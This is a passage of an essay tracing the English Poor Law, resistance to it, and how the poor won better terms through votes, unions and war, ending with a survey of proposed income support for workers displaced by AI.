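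Conservatives coined the word "Poplarism" for high-spending Labour boards, and in January 1926 the *Daily Mail* reported that Stanley Baldwin's government was preparing to act against it. *Poor Law Relief* (1926), a version of the report in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, lists three proposals: taking the vote from people on relief, barring employees of guardians and councils from standing for local office, and letting the Minister of Health replace boards of guardians. The report's complaint that these boards made it more profitable for a man to draw relief than to work resembles the one Senior and Chadwick made about parishes in 1834.

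Parliament enacted only the last of these proposals that year, in the Board of Guardians (Default) Act. The minister, Neville Chamberlain, used it to replace the elected boards at West Ham in Essex, Chester-le-Street in County Durham and Bedwellty in south Wales with his own appointees. All three boards had run into debt through heavy spending on relief. People there kept their votes, but the boards they had elected no longer decided anything. Robert Tasker, a Conservative MP who supported the Act, told the Commons that the appointed guardians had cut spending considerably and sent many idle people back to work. His second claim has the same weakness as the workhouse test, because a man who came off relief had not necessarily found work.

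### Should recipients vote on their own relief?

Some Conservatives still wanted to restore the disqualification. *British Franchise* (Ashburton Guardian, January 1928) reported that the government might add it to the bill giving women the vote on the same terms as men, to win over supporters who disliked the bill. Ministers left it out. On 28 March, the day before the Home Secretary introduced the bill, George Harvey, the Conservative MP for Kennington, asked the Commons to bring back "some measure of disqualification" for guardians' elections only. Hansard records MPs arguing both sides at length.

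Harvey relied on the Royal Commission on the Poor Laws of 1909, whose majority held that people who failed to manage their own affairs should not have legal power over the affairs of others. But the majority did not want to disqualify everybody who had needed brief help, so it recommended disqualifying only those who had received relief, other than medical relief, for at least three months in the year.

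Captain Austin Hudson, another Conservative, made the argument more carefully. He thought it wrong for anyone who received money from the guardians to vote in an election where the amount was at issue. He accepted that politicians promised benefits at every election, but he distinguished a party that promised tariffs, which was offering more work, from guardians, who handed cash to particular people who had helped to elect them. He insisted that he wanted to take away people's votes because they received relief, not because they were poor.

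Those who paid for relief often had no say in it. Harvey said that limited companies paid as much as 38% to 40% of the rates in some East End districts and had no vote there. Ratepayers in Westminster had almost no control over what Poplar's guardians did with the shared fund. Tasker said that working people also bore the cost through higher rents. He cited inspectors' reports on men who had drawn 44 shillings or more a week in relief for years, which he said was nearly as much as a skilled worker earned.

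Relief recipients voting together could in theory have decided a local election. In Shoreditch about one person in twelve was on relief, and across London only about a fifth of electors voted for guardians. If one elector in twelve was on relief and all of these recipients voted, while other electors turned out at the London rate, recipients would have cast nearly a third of the votes, compared with about 8% if everyone had turned out at the same rate.

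Labour's John Scurr, one of the Poplar councillors jailed in 1921, offered figures to show that this had not happened. He compared turnout in the guardians' elections of 1913, when people on outdoor relief could not vote, with turnout in 1925.

| Area | Turnout in 1913 (%) | Turnout in 1925 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poplar | 43.3 | 35.5 |
| Bermondsey | 40.1 | 29.7 |
| Holborn | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Chelsea | 24.2 | 20.7 |
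| Camberwell | 21.5 | 23.3 |
| All London | 21.3 | 19.8 |

Scurr reasoned that turnout should have gone up if recipients had rushed to vote themselves more money. His figures make a rush less likely but do not rule it out. Parliament had greatly enlarged the electorate between the two dates, so a lower turnout percentage could still mean more votes, and nobody recorded whether voters were on relief. Ernest Evans, a Liberal, argued that there were too few recipients to swing many elections, because 75% of them were women and young people. But many of the women could vote for guardians by then, so he understated how many recipients could vote.

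Hugh Dalton, a Labour MP and economist, attacked the principle. He said that if it was immoral to vote for a material benefit, the rule would disqualify far more people than the poor. Rich men had voted for a party that cut their super-tax, landlords hoped for lower rates on farmland, and manufacturers wanted duties on foreign goods. He also said a poor man needed his vote more, because a rich man had many other ways to put pressure on a government. The tax example makes Hudson's distinction between cash and other benefits hard to maintain, since a tax cut also leaves a particular person with more money. Dalton's answer to the complaint about control was weaker, because a super-tax payer voted in the same national election as the people who had to make up the difference, while a Westminster ratepayer had no vote in Poplar. That was a reason to change how London shared and supervised the money,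 but not to take votes away from people in Poplar.

Several Conservatives opposed Harvey too. Sir Robert Newman, who had been a guardian for 30 years, thought it absurd to tell a man that he was too poor to vote for a guardian but rich enough to vote for an MP. He pointed out that an old-age pensioner would keep his vote while a man a year or two younger, on half as much money from the guardians, would lose his. The Marquess of Hartington thought low turnout was the real danger, and that barring recipients would make other voters think they need not bother to vote. Lumley said that Parliament should deal with the guardians who misspent the money, as it already could under the 1926 Act. He also objected in principle to disqualifying people whose votes Parliament disliked.

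The Home Secretary, Sir William Joynson-Hicks, sided with the opponents. According to The Spectator, he said that disqualification had depended "not on the ethics of the pauper, but the time he was one", so restoring it would bring back many injustices. He thought it better to punish those who offered bribes than those who took them, and better still to remove the temptation by reforming the Poor Law. Harvey withdrew his motion.

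The next year Parliament passed the reform he had in mind, which Labour also wanted. It replaced the guardians with county and county borough councils, which had many other duties. In January 1935 unemployed people without insurance began to move to the Unemployment Assistance Board, whose members the government appointed. They could still vote, but they no longer elected the people who set their payments.

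## How did the poor resist, and what won them better terms?

Farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830, and four years later Parliament made relief harsher. Textile workers in the north, with support from mill owners and local officials, kept the workhouse out of some towns for decades. Parliament did not offer the poor much better terms until 1906, when most working men had the vote. The Poor Law lasted until a Labour government repealed it in 1948.

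### The Swing riots

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in late November and had mostly ended by March 1831. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, count nearly 3,000 incidents. Labourers burned barns and hayricks, broke threshing machines, extorted money, attacked poor law officials and sent farmers threatening letters, some in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". They demanded higher wages, more work and an end to the mixing of wages with poor relief.

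Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether these machines caused the riots. They located the machines using farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others.

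That comparison could mislead because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on light soils rather than heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more violent before. This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots for each extra machine, which is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3. The newspaper search also missed most machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but the search had found advertisements for machines in only 36 of them. If it missed machines at that rate everywhere, the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots for each machine in use. Wheat farming also left men idle in winter for other reasons, so soil may have affected the riots in other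 ways than through machines.

Machines caused less unrest where labourers had other options. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep.

Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that poverty and dependence on farm work started the riots, and that each outbreak then set off others nearby, which more than tripled the effect of local conditions. According to Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell's *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (2021), news travelled through personal and trading contacts rather than newspapers or transport links. The historian Roger Wells gives politics a larger role. Labourers in Kent and Sussex knew about that summer's revolutions on the Continent, and the radical journalist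 William Cobbett lectured in the south-east in October. In an extract on The Peel Web, the Poor Law inquiry named smuggling as a main cause of the trouble in Sussex and East Kent, because it accustomed labourers to acting in gangs at night and to a standard of living that honest work could not pay for.

The rioters won some local concessions. *The Sussex Labourers' Revolt* describes how labourers at Brede humiliated an overseer by putting him in the parish cart, after which he treated the poor better and several nearby parishes dismissed their assistant overseers. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the abstract of the published article does not mention this finding.

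The authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people over the riots by December 1830, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them. In 1832 ministers appointed the Royal Commission whose report led to the New Poor Law. The riots persuaded many landowners that the existing system no longer kept the peace, but they only partly explain the Act, because the cost of relief and the arguments of the political economists also motivated the commissioners. The labourers had asked for wages that did not depend on relief, and Parliament tried to separate wages from relief by taking away the relief.

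### Resistance in the rural south

The New Poor Law reached the farming counties first. In May 1835 a crowd gathered at Ampthill in Bedfordshire, demanding "Blood or bread", and dispersed only after a magistrate read the Riot Act. According to *Opposing the 1834 Poor Law Act* (2010), labourers elsewhere occupied workhouses, and some believed the food contained something to make them infertile. The worst disturbances were in Suffolk. Many clergymen and gentry sympathised, and some petitioned against the Act. Even so, the new system was operating across the agricultural south by mid-1836.

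Southern labourers had no lasting organisation. They lived in scattered villages, and the arrests of 1830 had shown them the danger of rioting. Their employers were often tenant farmers who sat on the boards of guardians and could easily replace a troublemaker in winter. Above all, the demand for reform had come mainly from landowners in the rural south, as The Victorian Web notes, so labourers there were resisting the people who governed them locally.

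In Hansard's *Repeal of the New Poor Law* (1838), the MP Thomas Wakley argued that workers got better terms where they could organise, and that the law was strict in country districts "where no combination existed". He contrasted Nottingham with Holbeach in rural Lincolnshire. At Nottingham, the local gentry had raised £5,000 to support the unemployed while the law was coming in, and when the money ran out, the guardians gave able-bodied men outdoor work paid from the rates. At Holbeach, the guardians asked permission to help labourers whom the winter weather had put out of work, and the Commissioners refused. Wakley was a committed opponent of the law, and Nottingham also had far too many unemployed for its workhouse. But the Holbeach case shows that a sympathetic board was not enough if the Commissioners did not fear disorder.

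### The northern campaign

The Commissioners began to introduce the new Poor Law in the industrial north at the end of 1836, just as a slump was throwing textile workers out of work. The workers' existing network of Short-time Committees, which had campaigned for a ten-hour working day, now turned against the law. The Peel Web's *The Anti-Poor Law Movement* lists the leaders the two campaigns shared: Richard Oastler, a land steward near Huddersfield; the Nonconformist preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens; the squire William Busfeild Ferrand; and John Fielden, who owned cotton mills at Todmorden and sat in Parliament for Oldham. Tories who believed that the rich had a Christian duty to the poor joined radicals who thought relief was a right, and both groups resented officials from London.

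Many ratepayers agreed with them, because northern relief was already cheap. Fielden told the Commons in 1838 that Oldham spent 1s. 2¼d. per inhabitant on relief in a year. In 125 of the new unions, the cost of running the system, before any relief was given, was nearly twice that. The comparison favoured Oldham, since most of the new unions were in farming districts with much more poverty, but it still gave northern ratepayers good reason to doubt that a workhouse would save them money.

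Campaigners petitioned Parliament, and Fielden once counted 895 petitions with 286,646 signatures (Hansard). They also stood for election as guardians to obstruct the Act, boycotted shopkeepers who supported it, and threatened new boards to stop them appointing a clerk, without whom the boards could do no business. Their speeches included lurid stories of cruelty in southern workhouses. The Commission, which was hardly neutral, investigated and reported that some were true, many were half-truths and a few were invented.

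Some of the campaign was violent. A crowd wrecked the Huddersfield workhouse in June 1837, and the guardians there defied the Commission for more than a year. Alfred Power, the official in charge of the district, wanted to force them to comply, but Lord John Russell, the Home Secretary, overruled him and had the Commissioners withdraw their instructions. At Bradford, troops had to protect the guardians from rioters.

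The longest struggle was at Todmorden, on the border of Lancashire and Yorkshire. Fielden closed his mills on 6 July 1838, the day the guardians were due to take over relief. According to Calderdale Council's *Poor Law Opposition*, he meant to make the new system responsible for 3,000 workers and dependants at once. The guardians held firm, magistrates brought in cavalry, and the mills reopened ten days later. The overseers of two townships then refused to hand over any money. When two constables came to seize an overseer's goods on 16 November, a bell rang in one of the Fielden factories and workers poured out. The crowd beat the constables and stripped them of their clothes, according to the Commissioners' account in The Peel Web's *Joseph Fielden's opposition to the Poor Law Amendment Act, 1836-8*. Five days later another crowd attacked the homes and mills of people who supported the law.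 The authorities arrested forty men but jailed only one, and nobody would testify against Fielden.

Although troops stayed in the town after the riots, the guardians were frightened, and by 1840 they were giving relief much as the townships had done before. In 1844 the Commission let the union do without a new workhouse. On 1 January 1863, during the cotton famine, the union was supporting 4,783 able-bodied people outside the workhouse and none inside, according to Vision of Britain's *Todmorden Poor Law Union/Registration District (RegD/PLU)*. The central authority eventually threatened to dissolve the union, and in 1878 Todmorden became the last union in England to open a workhouse (*Todmorden, West Riding of Yorkshire (originally Lancashire)*).

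Elsewhere in the north, the Commissioners at first set up boards only for registering births, marriages and deaths. When the boards took over relief, the rules let them keep the old system. Most northern workhouses were built in the 1850s and 1860s. Violence probably mattered less than the guardians' attitude. One assistant commissioner wrote in 1838 that "the rabble are easily quieted", but that a hostile majority on a board made everything extremely difficult. In Wales, opponents of the Act won many board elections in 1837. They achieved little in the south, where unions were already building workhouses, but in the centre and north they fought the Commissioners to a stalemate.

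The Commissioners also had practical reasons to give way. No town could build a workhouse large enough for a slump, and outdoor relief was cheaper. Protest and obstruction made the Commissioners accept this sooner and, in Todmorden, kept the concession in place for a generation.

### From the Poor Law to the Charter

Once the feared workhouses failed to appear, many working men left the movement. They had also begun to disagree with their Tory allies, who wanted the rich to look after the poor but did not want the poor to have the vote. In May 1838 the London Working Men's Association published the People's Charter, which demanded a vote for every man, a secret ballot, electoral districts of equal size, annual elections, pay for MPs and an end to the rule that MPs must own property. According to the historian Amy Lloyd, agitation against the Poor Law in the north quickly turned into support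 for the Charter. Stephens and other leaders moved straight from one campaign to the other, according to *Chartist Movement*, an encyclopedia article.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class but almost no labourers, and the Parliament elected under it passed the New Poor Law two years later. Chartists concluded that they would keep getting such laws until they could choose the people who made them. Their second petition, in 1842, carried about 3.3 million signatures and also demanded the repeal of the 1834 Act. It lost some support because Scottish Chartists objected to including the Poor Law and the union with Ireland, as Minor Victorian Writers' *The Chartist Movement* recounts.

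Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. In August 1842 workers across the industrial districts went on strike, many of them for the Charter, but the strikes collapsed within weeks. Trade was bad, so employers had less to lose from a stoppage and could hire from the many unemployed, while unions had small funds (The Peel Web). All the Charter's demands except annual elections became law, most of them decades after the movement had collapsed.

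Party competition did not help the poor in these years either. Fielden claimed in 1841 that the Whigs had lost office because they clung to the Poor Law (Hansard), but the Conservatives who replaced them kept the law, and their Home Secretary declared himself pledged to its principles. Few of the people the law harmed could vote, and the leaders of both parties supported it.

### How workers replaced the Poor Law

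Workers in steady jobs avoided relief, rather than improving it, by insuring themselves through friendly societies and trade unions. A member's claim did not depend on a guardian's opinion of his character. But members paid their contributions out of wages, so casual labourers and widows, who most needed insurance, could seldom afford it.

Parliament gave unions secure legal status in 1871 and legalised peaceful picketing in 1875. Strikes worked best when employers were busy. In 1889 the London dockers, among the worst-paid workers in the country, won a minimum of sixpence an hour. Such victories reduced the number of families who needed relief but did not change the terms of relief for the rest.

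The vote was slow to win the poor better terms. The Reform Act of 1867 enfranchised many working men in the towns, but within four years unions of parishes had begun the Crusade Against Outrelief, which made relief harsher. Another Act extended the vote to many farm workers in 1884. *Poor Law reform 1834* (2010) quotes the historian Ursula Henriques, who held that the principles of 1834 lost their influence only after the working class had the vote and attitudes to poverty and unemployment had begun to change, around 1900. The delay had several probable causes. The poorest men still could not vote, partly because receiving relief disqualified them. Better-paid workers had their own insurance and often shared the general contempt for paupers. Until the trade unions helped to found the Labour Party in 1900, no party depended on working people's support.

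Labour won 29 seats in 1906, and the Liberal government that took office that winter began providing help without going through the guardians. The government let local authorities provide free school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. That summer the Liberals lost two parliamentary seats, one to Labour and one to an independent socialist, and the next year they introduced pensions of up to five shillings a week for poor people over 70. In 1911 they added national insurance against sickness for most manual workers and against unemployment in a few industries. Workers and employers paid into it, and friendly societies and unions helped run the sickness scheme, so Parliament was adapting a system workers had built for themselves.

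The pensions were unusual because the people who received them had very little power. They were too old to work or fight, and most were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections. But working families with votes wanted them to have the money because they would otherwise have had to support their parents, and ratepayers stood to save on relief. Richer taxpayers resisted paying for them. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes, partly to pay for pensions. Parliament limited the Lords' powers in 1911, after two general elections.

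After the First World War, nearly all men and most women over 30 had the vote, and governments extended insurance to most workers. When the new Unemployment Assistance Board introduced national scales in January 1935, many claimants' payments fell. Huge crowds marched in south Wales, and protests spread to other depressed areas. Within about a month, ministers suspended the cuts and let claimants receive the old rate or the new one, whichever was higher. Employers did not need the claimants' labour, but the claimants could vote, and MPs from several parties took up their complaint.

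The Second World War finished the process. In 1941 the government abolished the household means test, under which officials counted the earnings of a claimant's relatives. William Beveridge, a former civil servant, proposed a single system of insurance for everyone in a December 1942 report that sold in huge numbers. Parliament legislated for family allowances in June 1945, shortly before Labour won a large majority in the general election. Under the Labour government, Parliament added national insurance and a free health service by 1948. Boyer quotes Lynn Hollen Lees's description of governments leaving the Poor Law "to die by attrition and surgical removals of essential organs". They did not repeal it outright before 1948.

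### Why did the people in power give way?

One influential answer is that fear of revolution won the poor better terms. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a ruling class can calm a crowd by promising help, but the crowd knows the promise may be broken once it goes home. Extending the vote makes the promise more believable, because voters can defend what they have won. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced parliamentary reform during the Swing riots, told the Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

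The evidence on whether riots helped win the Reform Bill is mixed. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and found that those close to riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-examined their data and concluded that the result depended on wrongly treating the effect of riots as uniform and steady. He found no good evidence that riots or frightened voters carried the bill.

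Aidt and Franck gave fear a smaller part in a later study. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* examines the vote of 22 March 1831, when the Commons approved the bill by 302 to 301. It compares how MPs voted with the riots, petitions and public meetings in the areas that elected them, and with what each MP stood to gain or lose. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence. Urban riots had some influence, but rural riots had none. MPs from counties that would gain seats were more likely to vote yes. Because the bill passed by one vote, almost any influence could have been decisive, so the study is better at ranking the causes than at showing that any one of them was necessary.

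Fear also explains the later dates poorly. If fear won the Reform Act of 1832, the Act gave the vote to middle-class householders, and two years later the poor got the workhouse. The Chartist years were at least as alarming, but Parliament conceded nothing on the vote. Fear is a more persuasive explanation for 1918 to 1920, when revolutions had broken out in Russia and Germany, millions of soldiers were coming home, and the government hurried to provide payments for the unemployed.

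The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico think that elites can choose to share power without any threat. When few people can vote, politicians win by doing favours for small groups. Members of the elite who miss out on these favours may prefer a larger electorate, because politicians then have to offer things that benefit everybody, such as clean water. This theory fits the sanitary reforms of Victorian towns better than it fits poor relief, but Chapman found that towns spent less on public goods after the poor gained the vote, which limits the theory even there. Divisions among the powerful mattered more directly in the north after 1837, when mill owners and Tory squires helped the poor to obstruct a law that other landowners had demanded. They mattered again in 1867, when the Conservatives passed a Reform Act that extended the vote further than the Liberals had proposed the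 year before.

The need for soldiers explains several of the twentieth-century reforms. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, the army rejected many volunteers as unfit, and the resulting alarm helped bring about school meals and medical inspections. The extension of the vote in 1918 and the laws of 1945 to 1948 both followed wars in which the government had conscripted millions. But pensions for people over 70 had no military use. Britain also fought France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, but its labourers got no lasting reward. Caprettini and Voth even found more riots in 1830 in parishes that had probably sent more men to fight, and those veterans had no vote.

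Employers' need for workers explains some of the relief the poor received, but it was not the main cause of better terms. Farmers before 1834 and mill owners in the 1840s used relief to keep workers nearby until they needed them again, while handloom weavers, whom nobody expected to need, got less. Between the wars, however, real spending on relief more than doubled even though unemployment was high for years. The poor then had little value to employers but more political power than they had ever had.

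Competition for votes is the explanation that best fits the dates of changes from 1906 onwards. It accounts for pensions for the elderly, the growth of relief in the slump and the failure of the 1935 cuts. It explains nothing before 1867 and little in the forty years after, so the vote seems not to have been enough without a party that depended on poorer voters. Unions largely built that party with money from their members' wages, which makes it hard to treat political power as fully separate from work. In the 1940s the poor were voters, soldiers and scarce workers at the same time, and nobody can say how much each role contributed to the 1948 settlement.

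The table sets out what the poor and their supporters gained by each method, and how far it relied on employers wanting their labour.

| Lever | What it won | Did it depend on the poor being needed for work? |
|---|---|---|
| Riot | Local concessions in 1830 and delay in Huddersfield and Todmorden; the Swing riots also brought mass arrests and, within four years, a harsher law | No, but it achieved little without allies |
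| Strike | Better wages in good times, as for the dockers in 1889; the strikes of 1842 failed in a slump | Yes, directly |
| Vote | Little for forty years after 1867, then pensions, insurance, more generous relief between the wars and the laws of 1945–48 | Not directly, but unions paid for the party that made it effective |
| Military service | School meals and medical inspections, and a stronger claim to the vote in 1918 and to the welfare state after 1945 | No, it depended on the state needing soldiers |
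| Mutual insurance | Independence from relief for members, and a model for the insurance of 1911 | Yes, because contributions came from wages |
| Elite allies | Decades without a workhouse in parts of the north, and later support for pensions from ratepayers | Partly: mill owners expected to need their workers again, but Tory paternalists and clergymen acted on principle or disliked control from London |

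## What support is proposed for people displaced by AI?

No country had lost most of its paid work to AI by December 2026, and it is a supposition that one will. US unemployment was 4.1% in October and had been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Governments, companies and campaigners are nevertheless proposing support for people who lose their jobs to AI, ranging from small wage top-ups to a high income for everyone.

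### How far displacement has gone

Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for cutting jobs. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, more than sixteen times the October number, and for 142,393 between January and November, or 21% of all cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures. The January to November AI cuts amount to fewer than one American job in a thousand. They were up 160% on the same months of 2025, while announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%.

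These figures rely on what employers say. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour market data did not support employers' explanation. The count can also miss losses, because a graduate who is never hired does not appear in any list of job cuts. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, cites research finding that employment has grown more slowly in recent years for entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI.

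AI can probably do more paid work than firms have given it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, though he has an interest in the claim. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a 2025 measurement by the evaluation group METR that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months. Yet they call AI's economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing disappointing so far, probably because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

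Forecasts of job losses from AI vary widely. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over fifteen years, under 2% of the total, and a similar number to appear. A report that the US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, well over half of the total. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, set out several scenarios for the US budget. In the worst, unemployment rises by two percentage points, the share of adults in the workforce falls by four, and the gains go to owners of capital, though most American adults still have a job.

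Politicians have said little about compensating people who lose out from AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to classify 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. When speakers proposed a response to AI's effect on work, 55.2% of the mentions concerned investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation such as benefits, shorter hours or basic income. Almost all the mentions of compensation came from the left.

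### Help that depends on having a job

Amodei proposes incentives to keep people employed first, then long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He writes that "we should readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of the job incentives, because AI should make the economy productive enough to offset them.

A retention credit would cut a company's taxes for several years if it adopted AI and moved its workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. The government's money would go to the employer, and the worker would receive an ordinary wage. Congress would set the terms, and each employer would decide whom to keep. In its policy framework, published alongside the essay in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

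Wage insurance pays the worker directly. In an early version by the economist Robert Litan, published by Brookings (2016), the government tops up the earnings of laid-off workers who take a worse-paid job. Suppose a woman loses a job paying $60,000 and finds one paying $40,000. If her insurance covers half the difference, she gets $10,000 a year until it runs out. If her pay then rises by a dollar, she loses 50 cents of the top-up, whereas the labourer at Stradbroke before 1834 lost the whole of every extra shilling.

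Anthropic would cap wage insurance payments and limit how long they last. It cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself by getting people back to work sooner, which reduces spending on unemployment benefits and raises income tax revenue, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance does not help people who cannot find a job at any wage.

Some of the help is private. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million for training schemes and incentives to keep people in work, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The fund comes to about $3,500 for each job that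 employers said they had cut because of AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Workers have no right to any of it, and the founders and donors can change the programme at any time.

### Longer unemployment benefits

American unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's old wage, usually for 26 weeks at most. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that it covers people who lost a job through no fault of their own and are looking for another. Employers fund it through payroll taxes, and each state sets the rate and the length within federal rules. A graduate who has never worked usually gets nothing.

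Since 1970 a federal programme has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that these extensions can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. It proposes making extensions automatic and uniform once unemployment reaches roughly 10%. Third Way, a centrist think tank, also wants automatic triggers, along with a national minimum benefit and federal wage insurance for workers above a certain age, and would have people at the top pay for it. Automatic triggers would take some power from whoever controls Congress in a slump, though a later Congress could still repeal them.

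A trigger based on the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In Dynan and colleagues' worst case, unemployment would rise only to about 6%, far short of Anthropic's 10% trigger, while twice as many percentage points of the adult population would leave the workforce. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income, but it does not set thresholds for them.

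Anthropic proposes "basic needs relief", a monthly payment to cover food, housing and health care for people who run out of benefits. New entrants to the labour market could claim it after a documented search for work, and people who took jobs in fields with shortages, such as elder care, would get more. The federal government would fund the payments, which have no stated end date. In practice, an official would have to judge whether each new entrant had searched hard enough, the kind of inquiry the workhouse test was meant to replace.

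Some plans would help only people displaced by AI. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Marinescu proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give them longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. She also proposes a separate income guarantee if joblessness became large and lasting. Proving that somebody lost a job because of AI could be hard. The United States has run a similar programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and Equitable Growth (2026) found that it failed to reach many of the people it was meant for.

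Litan has since widened his proposal in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), which estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Equitable Growth also published a set of proposals, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), arguing that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Both plans assume, as wage insurance does, that most people will eventually move to other work.

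Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants the government to deputise trade unions to run jobless benefits and retraining, partly to introduce unions to workers who have never dealt with one. The economist Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose public employment, such as census work, instead of unemployment benefit. She thinks the biggest obstacle to any long-term scheme is health insurance. Many Americans get it through an employer, and those who lose their jobs must pay the employer's share as well or find another plan. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, now has a work requirement.

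### The opponents

Solon, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, think more support would do harm. In the *Wall Street Journal*, they complained of a consensus for new training programmes, income supplements and "even a guaranteed minimum income". They wrote that earlier safety nets had failed and "have the potential to idle millions of workers". Equitable Growth also found problems with trade aid, but it blames the programme's poor reach and slow delivery, and would fix them.

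The evidence on idleness is mostly against Solon and Gramm, at least for temporary help. Anthropic cites studies finding that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession and the Covid pandemic, and that families cut spending sharply when benefits ended. Their case is stronger on training, since traditional government retraining has a mixed record, though shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

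The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a milder objection. It favors repairing ordinary support for anyone out of work over building something special for AI, because industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment. On the left, Democracy Journal's "Universal Economic Dignity, Not Universal Basic Income" argues that the goal of AI policy should be the economic dignity of workers and their families. Anthropic lists basic income as an option and also writes that "there is dignity in work".

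### Basic income

A universal basic income would go to every adult for life, whether or not they work. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted one permanently. Trials have generally found gains in well-being and small effects on how much people work. Most trials gave money to a limited group for a limited time, so they cannot show how people would behave if everybody expected the payment to last.

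Amodei would turn to a basic income, or something like it, only if job losses were large and permanent. He suggests funding it through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, but names no amount. Anthropic's framework reserves these measures for unemployment above its historical peak, a case for which the company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". In the meantime, the company would pay benefits for longer and gradually move everyone towards the same payment, because benefits proportional to a wage last earned years ago become hard to justify. It also warns that some of its early measures, which tie income to a job, could then make matters worse.

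Elon Musk expects that in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15, work will be optional and "there will be universal high income". Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as adding that people will not need to save, because poverty will have disappeared. The prediction includes no amount, source of money or body to run it, so it is more a forecast than a policy. Anyone who chose not to save because of it would have no legal guarantee of that income.

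The German government is discussing basic income more tentatively. *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Karsten Wildberger, the Christian Democrat digital minister, was still considering it as an answer to upheaval in the labour market. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a fellow Christian Democrat who has traditionally been cautious on the subject, then hinted at sympathy for it at the government's Digital Summit, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). Mureithi, who writes for a network that campaigns for basic income, reports that Merz thinks the question deserves serious consideration. The ministers have not proposed a payment, a tax to fund it or a date. Kirsten Herrmann of the campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen wants the payment in place before any labour market crisis.

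### Owning a share of AI

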